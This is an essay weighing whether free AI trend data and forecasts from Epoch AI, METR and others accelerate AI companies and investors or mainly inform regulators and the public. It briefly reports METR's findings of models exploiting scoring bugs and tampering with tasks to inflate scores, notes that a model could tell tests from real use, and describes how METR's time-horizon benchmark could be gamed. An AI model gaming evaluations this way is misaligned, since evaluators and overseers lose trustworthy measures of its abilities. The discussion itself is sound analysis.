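# Whether public AI trend data and forecasts tell AI companies and investors anything new

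## What public forecasters publish, who reads it, and what replaceability means

Public forecasters are organisations that publish free data, measurements or predictions about progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project. Their websites show how much computing power went into an AI model, how many AI chips a supplier shipped last quarter, the length of tasks the newest models can finish, and when a few researchers expect AI to take over AI research.

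Regulators, journalists, AI companies and the investors who finance those companies all use this material. The dispute is over its effect on the companies and investors. If a free chart leads a fund to invest more or helps a company direct its research better, the chart has contributed to acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would. Defenders of publishing reply that the industry already knows most of this, and that the readers who learn something new are outsiders: regulators, journalists, academics, civil society groups and the public.

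Epoch AI is a nonprofit founded by volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021. According to its *Making sense of AI*, they founded it after the success of a 2022 paper on the computing power behind AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, mostly in programming and AI research. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts and scenarios, most famously *AI 2027*. The three organisations publish measurements of models, estimates of inputs that companies mostly keep to themselves, and forecasts. In this debate, "trend data" means the measurements and input estimates tracked over time, which cover training compute, chips, data centres, costs and capabilities.

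### Measurements of models

Researchers usually measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100%. Models now pass through the range between these scores so fast that a single benchmark cannot show a long trend. METR and Epoch AI have each built a method for tracking longer trends.

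METR publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies on estimates. The METR researcher David Rein gave Filan some examples in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out which of a few files probably holds a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a small data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal representations someone has scrambled takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours. METR then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each human task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

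OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended; a model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. GPT-5's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

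The measure became famous for its growth rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. Rein told Filan in late 2025 that a four-month doubling time better fitted the models since 2024. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to give reliable values above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish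 tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the judgment tasks. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The individual points on the chart are imprecise, which matters to anyone basing a decision on it. In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He stands by the long-run slope but advises against caring whether one model sits 10% or 20% above another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of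 ten, so part of the rise on the chart was easier to achieve than it looked.

Epoch AI's answer to worn-out benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that it combines statistically from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

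1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Because Epoch AI fits all the benchmarks at once, it can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

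The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else against those two. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the scale in November 2026, but reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

### Compute, chips and money

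Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Companies often keep the figure private, but outsiders can estimate it. For example, if a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These numbers are invented, and for a real model the main work is finding out how many chips the company used and how long they ran.

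Epoch AI does this kind of reconstruction across the industry. Its *Publications* for November 2026 include an estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, equal in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s. They also put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the same quarter, against $433 million in 2023. They estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

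Whether a published number is new depends on the reader. Broadcom already knew what it had shipped, but a rival chip designer, a pension fund or a trade ministry might have learned it from Epoch AI.

### Forecasts

Forecasts build on the other two kinds of data. The AI Futures Project runs a model that predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the original version used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They also acknowledge that this method is weak because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, and people disagree strongly about how the trend will bend. The METR author quoted above reported that a single assumption about the bend can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050. By August 2026 the forecasters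 had added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

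Anyone can read that forecast, but much of the evidence behind it is available only to METR and Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

### Readers and paying clients

Epoch AI justifies publishing by pointing to information asymmetry, where one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another does not. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get a "limited and delayed view". "Delayed" implies that part of the insiders' advantage is learning things earlier.

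The same essay names AI developers, policy experts and journalists among Epoch AI's intended readers. It also lists paying clients: Google, the British government's technology department, an electricity research institute, and hardware, energy and investment firms. Clients pay at least what an industry consultant would charge. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI.

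When AI companies and investors pay public forecasters for consulting, it suggests that they learn something from them, because firms do not usually pay consultants' rates for what they already know. But this evidence is limited. A client may want a private report on its own situation, or a custom benchmark, and have no use for the free charts. And a client able to buy the analysis privately would still have it if the free version disappeared.

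The claim being tested is that free publication has little effect on AI companies and those who finance or supply them, and so causes little acceleration, but greatly benefits outsiders. These two parts need separate evidence. If the industry already knew everything in the charts and regulators didn't read them, publishing them would do no harm, but it would also have no benefit.

### Replaceability as lead time

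Replaceability is the degree to which an audience would have had the same information if nobody had published it, and how soon. It is useful to express this as a delay in months. Information that investors would have had four weeks later is highly replaceable for them, but much less replaceable for a regulator who would have waited a year.

Being a few months behind matters a good deal in a field that moves this fast. If the time horizon doubles every four months and is now 40 hours, a reader who is one month behind thinks it is about 34 hours, and one who is a year behind thinks it is 5 hours.

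Lead time alone does not give the effect of publishing. For each audience, that effect is the product of three quantities:

effect = months of earlier knowledge × change in behaviour per month × value of that change

The value is positive if the change is good and negative if it is bad, and the total is the sum of the values across audiences. In an example with invented numbers, investors would have found out one month later without the free chart, and a regulator twelve months later. The example assumes, for the sake of argument, that more investment does harm, that better-informed regulation does good, and that one unit of each counts the same.

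| Audience | Months gained | Change per month | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 12 | 1 | +1 | +12 |
| Investors, as responsive as the regulator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Investors, 20 times as responsive | 1 | 20 | −1 | −20 |

If both audiences are equally responsive, the total is +11 and publishing looks worthwhile. If investors are 20 times as responsive as outsiders, the total is −8. The total is zero when investors are 12 times as responsive, which is the ratio of the two lead times. So even if outsiders gain 12 times as many months as investors, publishing does good only if investors are less than 12 times as responsive. That isn't a safe assumption, because a fund can move a billion dollars in an afternoon, while a regulator may need two years to write a rule.

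People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the value column. Someone who wants AI sooner would put a plus sign next to investors. Sevilla writes that Epoch AI's staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society and that the organisation is neutral on the question. The sign can also change from one publication to the next, since a report that models fail at judgment may discourage investors as easily as a steep curve encourages them.

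The formula makes simplifications that could matter. It counts every month equally, although a regulator who learns something a week before a vote gains far more than one who learns it a week after. It also doesn't cover an audience that would never have found out. For that audience, the best substitute is the number of months until the fact stops mattering to any decision. Finally, the formula omits the effects of everyone knowing that everyone else has seen the same chart, which could exist even if each reader already had the number privately.

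### Could get it, had it, acted on it

Arguments about replaceability often don't distinguish between whether an audience could get the information, whether it had the information, and whether it acted on it.

Whether an audience could get the information itself depends on cost and access. A large fund could in principle reproduce a time-horizon measurement. METR puts the code and raw data online, and evaluating one model takes it about a thousand runs and one to two weeks. Building the tasks and timing humans on them costs the most, but an institution that manages billions could afford it. A parliamentary committee or a small newspaper realistically could not. None of this shows that any fund has reproduced the measurement. People often don't find out things they could, so a fund's ability to commission the work is weak evidence that it knew the result.

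Showing that an audience already had the information requires specific evidence, such as a dated memo, a private report or an internal forecast that predates the public one. The public forecast's popularity after release does little to show this. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the whole tech world as seeming, some days, to hang on the latest update to METR's graph. That suggests that people in the industry look at the graph, but it doesn't show whether they learn from it or check it against something they had already worked out.

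People can also see the chart and misunderstand it. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review said that readers often misinterpreted the original plot. An official might see the chart promptly but take an eight-hour time horizon to mean that AI can now do anybody's day job, a conclusion METR expressly rejects. The official would then spend the twelve months of extra lead time planning on a mistake, and the regulator's plus sign in the table would be wrong.

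Whether an audience acted on a publication is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires a decision that would have been different or come later without the publication. A fund that studied every update and then bought the shares it already planned to buy does not count as having acted on it, and neither does a ministry that circulated the chart but changed no plans.

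## The case that publishing mainly informs outsiders

The defence of publishing rests mostly on reasoning about who knew what, and much less on decisions traced to a chart. Its fullest statement is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), written before METR had published any time horizons. Christiano wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. He ran the research centre that housed the team and had helped to start it. Many of his readers feared that AI systems might take over, and some of them thought that measuring language models and publishing the results would make this happen sooner. Christiano shared the fear, but he thought that publishing would reduce the danger.

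He was writing about information on AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, the results, frank accounts of what the agents did well and badly, and even small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results. His list did not include chip shipments or forecasts.

### Who learns from a measurement

Christiano accepts that this information can speed AI up in two ways. People who underestimate the models may invest more once they see accurate results, and researchers who understand a model's weaknesses may fix them sooner. He thinks both effects are small, mainly because the people who learn something new are mostly outsiders.

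People who work with language models have watched them succeed and fail, so they have a much stronger intuitive sense than outsiders of what the models can do. A published measurement adds little to that, but it adds a lot for a legislator who has never used the models seriously. Christiano thinks the people who do the most to advance AI are also the ones whose behaviour depends least on such measurements.

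Extra enthusiasm also speeds up AI development less and less. In 2023 plenty of people already wanted to scale AI up as fast as they could, and they were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists. One more enthusiast mostly competes with the others for the same chips. But he argues that a clear and widely accepted measurement can make a large difference to policy, both in governments and inside AI companies, because people struggle to agree on a safety rule when half of them don't take the technology seriously.

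As for research, Christiano thought that recent progress had come from larger and more efficient models and had not depended much on understanding their abilities in detail. He also doubted that useful ideas stay hidden for long. His example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. Publishing the technique on release day would therefore have sped up its spread by a few weeks.

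Christiano weighed these harms against the danger of being taken by surprise. Developers who underestimate their own models will spend too little on security. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments will respond late, and people with reckless plans will find them easier to defend. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His overall "wild guess", for which he gave no calculation, was that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. By that estimate, the benefits would still exceed the harm if acceleration were four times as harmful as he believed, but not if it were ten times as harmful.

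Two of the benefits on this list come from changing what AI companies do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their staff already know what the models can do. Christiano calls published measurements "legible", and his answer would have to rest on that word. An engineer may sense that a model has become dangerous but have no evidence to show the colleague who sets the security budget. That is a reasonable distinction, but a measurement that helps the engineer win money for security could also help someone else at the company win money for a larger training run.

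Later evidence also suggests that people learn less reliably from working with models than Christiano assumed. A 2025 METR experiment found that software developers took 19% longer on their work when they used AI tools. METR's David Rein told Filan on the podcast AXRP that the developers had been "very miscalibrated" about how much the tools sped them up. These were open-source programmers, not researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, and judging your own speed is different from judging a model, but they misjudged the tools' effect even though they were using them on real work.

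Rein's own experience supports this. Before METR had its results, he was extremely sceptical of plotting capability against time, because he expected progress to depend on haphazard decisions by individual companies. The steady trend surprised him. He also said that METR's staff disagree about how good current systems are. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, made predictions for the rest of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

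Christiano's claim is more convincing for current capabilities than for the trend. Someone who uses a model all day has some idea of what it can do now, but knowing how fast models are improving takes consistent measurement over several years, which daily use doesn't provide. An AI company could measure this privately, but Christiano's argument from intuition doesn't show that any company had.

### A day now for half a day later

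Christiano also made an argument that would apply even if publishing did speed up agents. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in turning those models into good agents, many cheap improvements would remain to be made. He calls this an "overhang". Companies would make the improvements quickly once the incentives grew, and the resulting jump could be dangerous. Making some of them now leaves fewer for later, so progress will then be slower.

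He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. Suppose AI would otherwise reach some useful level in 2027 and a much more dangerous one in 2030. If better agents make the first level arrive a day earlier, then by his guess the second arrives only half a day earlier. The world has one day less to prepare before the useful level and half a day more between the two.

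Christiano thinks the time between them is worth more. Researchers can then study failures in systems that resemble the ones they are worried about, and policymakers respond mainly to what AI can already do. He guessed that such a day is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. Counted in 2023 days, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

net effect = (value of a later day × days given back) − 1.

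Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the days given back anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The conclusion changes completely over that range.

| Days given back | Net effect if a later day is worth 1 | If it is worth 2 | If it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's central guesses are that half a day comes back and that later days are worth twice as much as earlier ones. With those guesses, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. If nothing comes back, acceleration only does harm. If 0.9 days come back, the net benefit is nearly as large as the net harm when nothing does. If later days are worth no more than earlier ones, acceleration is harmful across his whole range. Christiano called the sign of the effect ambiguous, although he leaned towards thinking the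 trade was good. He still said he would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately.

The number of days given back can also be negative, which limits what the argument can defend. Speeding up every part of AI by one day brings everything forward by exactly one day, so the average across all parts must be zero. Neglected areas are above zero because they have room to expand later, and areas with heavy investment are below it. Christiano put software above zero but improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power well below it. As a made-up example, if better chips gave back −0.3 days, each day gained now would lose the equivalent of 1.6 days. The overhang argument therefore gives some defense of METR's work, which measures agents, but much less of Epoch AI's if its chip data encourages anyone to build more chip factories.

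Some people think AI progress has momentum, so that accelerating it now leads to more acceleration later. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI pointed strongly the other way, though he admitted that the issue was not straightforward. The momentum view has become more plausible since AI began to do AI research. If better agents help build the next agents, a day gained now could bring later milestones forward by more than a day. Christiano anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that AI labour makes later time both more valuable and harder to get back, and that these effects cancel, but they may not cancel exactly. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, so the question is no longer hypothetical.

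Christiano's comparison is also dated because he weighed a day in 2023 against a day when AI would be much more powerful, and some of those later days have now arrived. Speeding up agents in late 2026 uses up one of those more valuable days. The trade remains attractive only if days still further ahead are worth considerably more again. Christiano did expect that for policy, where he foresaw "multiple further doublings" in the value of a day.

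### What happened to the agents

Christiano also thought that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In an agent such as AutoGPT, which was popular in 2023, a language model works toward a goal in steps that people can read and judge. If such agents improved, weaker models could be just as useful, and people could more easily see what the whole system was doing. Replying to comments on his essay, he guessed that end-to-end training, in which developers reward an agent for the final result rather than for each step, would make at most a marginal difference.

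Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected end-to-end training in complicated environments to be the fastest route to better agents, and he thought the resulting agents would be hard to audit.

Habryka's prediction has been more accurate. The main technique behind recent agents is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a good result. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets METR's chart for an 80% success rate as showing stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. Christiano was right that models would gain a great deal from reasoning in writing and using tools, but companies improved those skills partly through this kind of reinforcement learning, which he had expected to matter little.

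He had also written that agents might become as useful as humans before anyone saw serious reward hacking, where a system gets a high score by cheating. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear cases in its own tests, where models exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task to get impossibly high scores. Cheating had therefore become a visible problem while AI tools were still slowing down the experienced programmers in an experiment METR published soon afterwards.

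The idea of an overhang has held up better. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that time horizons began to grow faster because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning towards the scale of the earlier stage of training. If that catching-up ended soon, it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total, which is roughly what we would expect from companies using up an overhang. *METR Time Horizons* also describes a possible path where doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. The recently reported doubling time is 3.6 months, so the slowdown that would cancel out the time gained has not yet appeared.

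None of this refutes Christiano's main argument. He gave his commenters two independent reasons to accept publication and said either was enough. You could favour sharing information about capabilities in general, or you could favour better agents of the readable kind. Events have weakened the second reason. Habryka never accepted that reason, but still guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

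### METR's reply to its critics

The success of the time-horizon chart drew a sharper complaint from one forum commenter, who found the measurements very helpful for forecasting but said they were close to the last benchmark companies should try to improve on. To score well, a model must act on its own for a long time, often on tasks relevant to building better AI. The commenter added that companies could run similar tests privately, but that a famous public chart encourages people to compare rivals.

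A METR researcher who had worked on the original paper answered in a personal capacity. The researcher wrote that AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, and explicitly aim for it. The public does not believe in it, the researcher wrote, so METR wants to tell people what the companies already think: that self-improvement could be technically feasible within a few years, that current systems can do tasks that take people hours, and that the trend is fairly consistent. METR then helps people use this information, for example by talking to policymakers and helping companies write safety policies, which the researcher said raises the benefits relative to the downsides.

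The researcher conceded that nobody can make a measure like this prominent during a boom without creating some hype. To judge how much harm it does, the researcher described what we would see if acceleration were the main effect: companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose between AI suppliers by time horizon, and public or leaked company roadmaps would set targets such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter. Chip makers probably did benefit from such targets, because Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, let them plan the next generation. The researcher thinks time horizons are much harder to plan around.

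This test is better than most in the debate because it names evidence someone could look for. But a fund manager who sees the chart can put more money into AI without a roadmap that includes a time horizon, and the company that receives the money doesn't need one either. The absence of such roadmaps is decent evidence that the chart is not steering research at AI companies, but weak evidence about investment. The test is also about whether acceleration is the primary effect, but a secondary effect could still be large enough to matter.

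Another commenter, writing as an insider at a leading AI company, supported the reply. The commenter wrote that such companies now have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom don't know or care about benchmarks when they choose a product. The company did care about long tasks and AI research, the commenter added, but METR's benchmark played no part in that. The commenter is an interested party, but also in a position to know. Like the roadmap test, this testimony doesn't cover investors.

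It is now easy to confirm that companies already aim for self-improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, using public benchmarks and unpublished internal data. It says that the company has not got there and that the outcome is not inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This weakens the other half of the METR researcher's contrast, because anyone can now read about the goal on a company's own website. Outsiders may still want METR's figures as a check, because a company has reasons to exaggerate its progress or play it down.

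A company can also aim for self-improving AI without knowing how close it is. Rein told AXRP that METR measures general capabilities mainly to find out how near the world is to rapid acceleration driven by AI research, and whether such acceleration is possible at all. Shortages of computing power or data might hold progress back even if AI could do all the work of human researchers. If METR finds these questions hard to answer, a company's belief in self-improvement does not show that it already knew the answers.

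*The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, describes Silicon Valley as abuzz with numbers about AI progress but policymakers as largely unaware of what is coming. This supports the claim that policymakers know less than the industry, but not the claim that the industry learns nothing from METR.

METR (2025) acknowledged that many people took the results of its time-horizon paper to cover all tasks, when they covered only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the accompanying blog post. If policy responds to clarity, as Christiano argued, then some of the benefit he expected was lost because people misread the results.

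### Cotra's survey

People who worry about AI risk have mostly favored publication when asked. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wanted to pay researchers to develop better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected this to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm because good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and could support rules that require more precautions as models become more capable.

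She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If many people could each take a risky step, the most optimistic one is likely to take it, even when most others think it's a mistake. So before going ahead, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and tried to include the main schools of thought.

Thirty of them answered. When asked whether the funding programme would be positive or negative, ignoring whether the money could be better spent elsewhere, 25 said positive or leaned that way. One leaned negative, nobody chose "negative" outright, and four had no idea, including Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI. First reactions were more mixed. Sixteen people instinctively liked the programme, while 11 said they were torn or it was complicated.

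A reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, and began her message to them by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. The answers were not anonymous, so a researcher who hoped for a grant had an obvious reason not to call the idea harmful. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, so ARC Evals could not apply for the money.

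Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a bare majority. The social pressure is a more serious problem than the missing replies, since it could have affected any of the 25. But it doesn't easily explain why so many people admitted to being torn, or why the public answers included real criticism. Soares wrote that evaluations might give a false sense of security. Habryka leaned positive, but said this depended on how much cutting-edge work on agents the money would pay for.

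The survey shows that, in 2023, many specialists who feared AI thought better measurement was worth some acceleration, but defenders need a broader conclusion. It doesn't show that the acceleration was small. Cotra had told respondents to expect some, and she didn't ask who would learn from the results. They were also judging future research grants, and had not yet seen how investors and journalists would interpret a chart that became famous. By 2026, someone who had built one of METR's test tasks was less proud of having done such work, according to *Measuring is not enough anymore*.

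### Epoch AI and the value of speed

Epoch AI gives different reasons for publishing, which don't depend on the industry already being well informed. Sevilla, its director, argues that people will make better decisions on average if everyone knows more about AI, although he expects to disagree with some of those decisions. Epoch AI says investment decisions are among those that need up-to-date data. When it does private work for a paying client, it prefers projects whose results it can also publish, partly because published results reach audiences it would not have thought of. Sevilla also recalls that when Epoch AI started, there was little public analysis of where AI was heading.

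He acknowledges that many of Epoch AI's projects may help to advance AI, including its work on mathematics benchmarks and on what limits the growth of AI models. Epoch AI will take on projects that speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Because the organisation is neutral on whether faster AI is good, it has no official reason to count acceleration as a harm.

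METR cannot be so relaxed, because its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it warns that people could lose control of AI before they have had time to respond. On that view, a chart that leaves people less time to respond does some harm, and its benefits must be large enough to make up for that.

In 2025 Sevilla wrote that he personally supported faster AI development, on balance, so that people could benefit from it earlier. He said the health of some of his older relatives might depend on whether rapid growth driven by AI came in ten years or twenty. He had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he did worry about a few people gaining too much power and about humanity gradually losing influence. He would not accept a 100-year delay even if it reduced the chance of AI being bad for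 the world from 15% to 1%, though he would seriously consider one that made that chance a hundred times smaller. He stressed that his colleagues held a range of views and that he was not speaking for Epoch AI.

Someone who agrees with Sevilla has little need to know whether investors already had the data. If more investment in AI counts as good, the investors' −20 in the earlier invented example becomes +20, and the total rises from −8 to +32. Publishing then looks good whether investors learned a lot from the chart or nothing. Christiano and METR's researchers think acceleration does harm, so their case depends on how much investors and companies learn.

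## The case that public charts help the industry most

Critics of publication care more about who acts on the information than about who already had it. One critic, who has worked on several evaluations of AI capabilities and built one of the tasks METR uses, published *Measuring is not enough anymore* in June 2026. The author shares METR's goal of preventing an AI catastrophe and thinks almost all of its work is very helpful, but has doubts about the time-horizon chart and other measurements of general capability, including those by Epoch AI and AI companies' own evaluation teams.

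### Whose decisions the chart informs

AI safety researchers use the chart. If a researcher argues that a model is safe because it can't carry out some dangerous plan, it helps to know how long a task the model can complete. The trend also helps researchers decide what to work on over the next few months or years.

But the chart has reached far beyond researchers. The author cites a New York Times profile of METR, an Atlantic article that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and a post by the venture capital firm Sequoia that treated the trend as the one to bet on. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the chart "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". As far as the author can tell, the most widely read pieces emphasize safety no more than other writing about advanced AI does.

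The author also argues that when AI replaces workers, AI companies, investors and suppliers make money, while everyone else faces lost jobs and added danger. The author thinks the chart is more useful to those who profit. So if AI risk is partly a struggle between the industry and the public, the chart does harm by helping the industry.

The author also thinks the public has little left to learn, because many people now use advanced AI every day and anyone interested enough to study the chart already has a good idea of what AI can do. Christiano made the same argument about people in the industry, but it is weaker when applied to the public. The author concedes that most people's impressions are about six months old. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, these people would think a model with a 40-hour time horizon had a 13-hour one. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has also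 never seen it attempt a programming task that takes a week.

The author admits that the list of influential articles is biased and incomplete, and that it leaves out private information. It would miss an official who used the chart in an internal briefing or a fund that used it in a confidential memo. It also doesn't show how long any of these readers would have waited for the same information without METR.

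### Governments and the replies

The best objection the author could think of is that governments also learn from the chart, and they probably serve their citizens' interests better than private companies do. The essay's example is an article calling for stronger safeguards, but it shows an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, using this sort of evidence rather than an official. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives a better example, noting that METR's measure fed into the *AI 2027* forecast, which reached millions of people, including the US Vice President.

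The author is less certain than the essay's title suggests. The chart may shift power from the general public to governments, investors and AI companies, which the author says could be good or bad on balance. The author's overall guess is that the chart makes catastrophe more likely, but this guess depends heavily on how governments behave. If governments use what they learn to protect the public, it makes little sense to group them with investors.

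One reader replied that METR published the chart only in March 2025, so it can't have influenced any model released before then. METR's David Rein recalled on AXRP that a colleague drew the first version in December 2024 using only that year's models, and that the time horizon was already doubling every four months. The faster pace therefore began before the chart was public. But this doesn't address the worry about money that investors have put into AI since the chart's publication.

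The same reader argued that AI capabilities follow from a model's computing power and data, much like a law of physics, and don't depend on anybody's will. This overlooks the people who pay for the computing power. Rein said that spending on AI training may also have grown exponentially, and that this could be what produces the trend. If so, progress might slow once nobody can afford larger data centres. A chart that kept investors willing to pay would then help to keep the trend going, which is why the essay compares it to Moore's law.

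The author would prefer evaluations that push AI development in a better direction, such as measuring how easily people can monitor a model. A developer who tries to improve that score has to make the model easier to oversee. The reader answered that METR already uses time horizons to reach conclusions about safety. For GPT-5.1, METR extrapolated the trend aggressively and judged that another six months of development would pose little risk of the kinds it was considering. This is a real safety use of the chart, but METR could have made the same calculation without publishing it.

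### The New York Times account

Kevin Roose of The New York Times visited METR's Berkeley office in April 2026. His article, also published in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, says AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers study METR's chart with "Talmudic intensity". Some want to know whether the boom is slowing down or speeding up, and others are looking for support for what they already believe. Optimists cite the chart as evidence that AI will soon do most of what a skilled person can do, while people who worry about AI safety cite it as evidence that disaster is near.

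METR told Roose that it wasn't rooting for either side and wanted to find out what was happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions. Its money comes mainly from philanthropies, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

Roose also writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. If companies do set out to raise their time horizons, that is close to the evidence of harm that METR's own researcher said was missing. But Roose doesn't describe any company setting a time-horizon target. Rival companies would try to build the best model anyway and would need the chips to do it, and the best model will usually have the longest time horizon. Much the same competition and spending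 could therefore have happened without METR's chart.

It might be possible to tell whether a company is training its models to score well on METR's chart. If it is, its models should do better on the tasks METR has described publicly than on equally hard tasks that METR has kept private. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, the best models' time horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and many in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy training data for similar tasks, and solving one or two more of the 14 would raise its score significantly. The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this, since they had other reasons to train models on such work.

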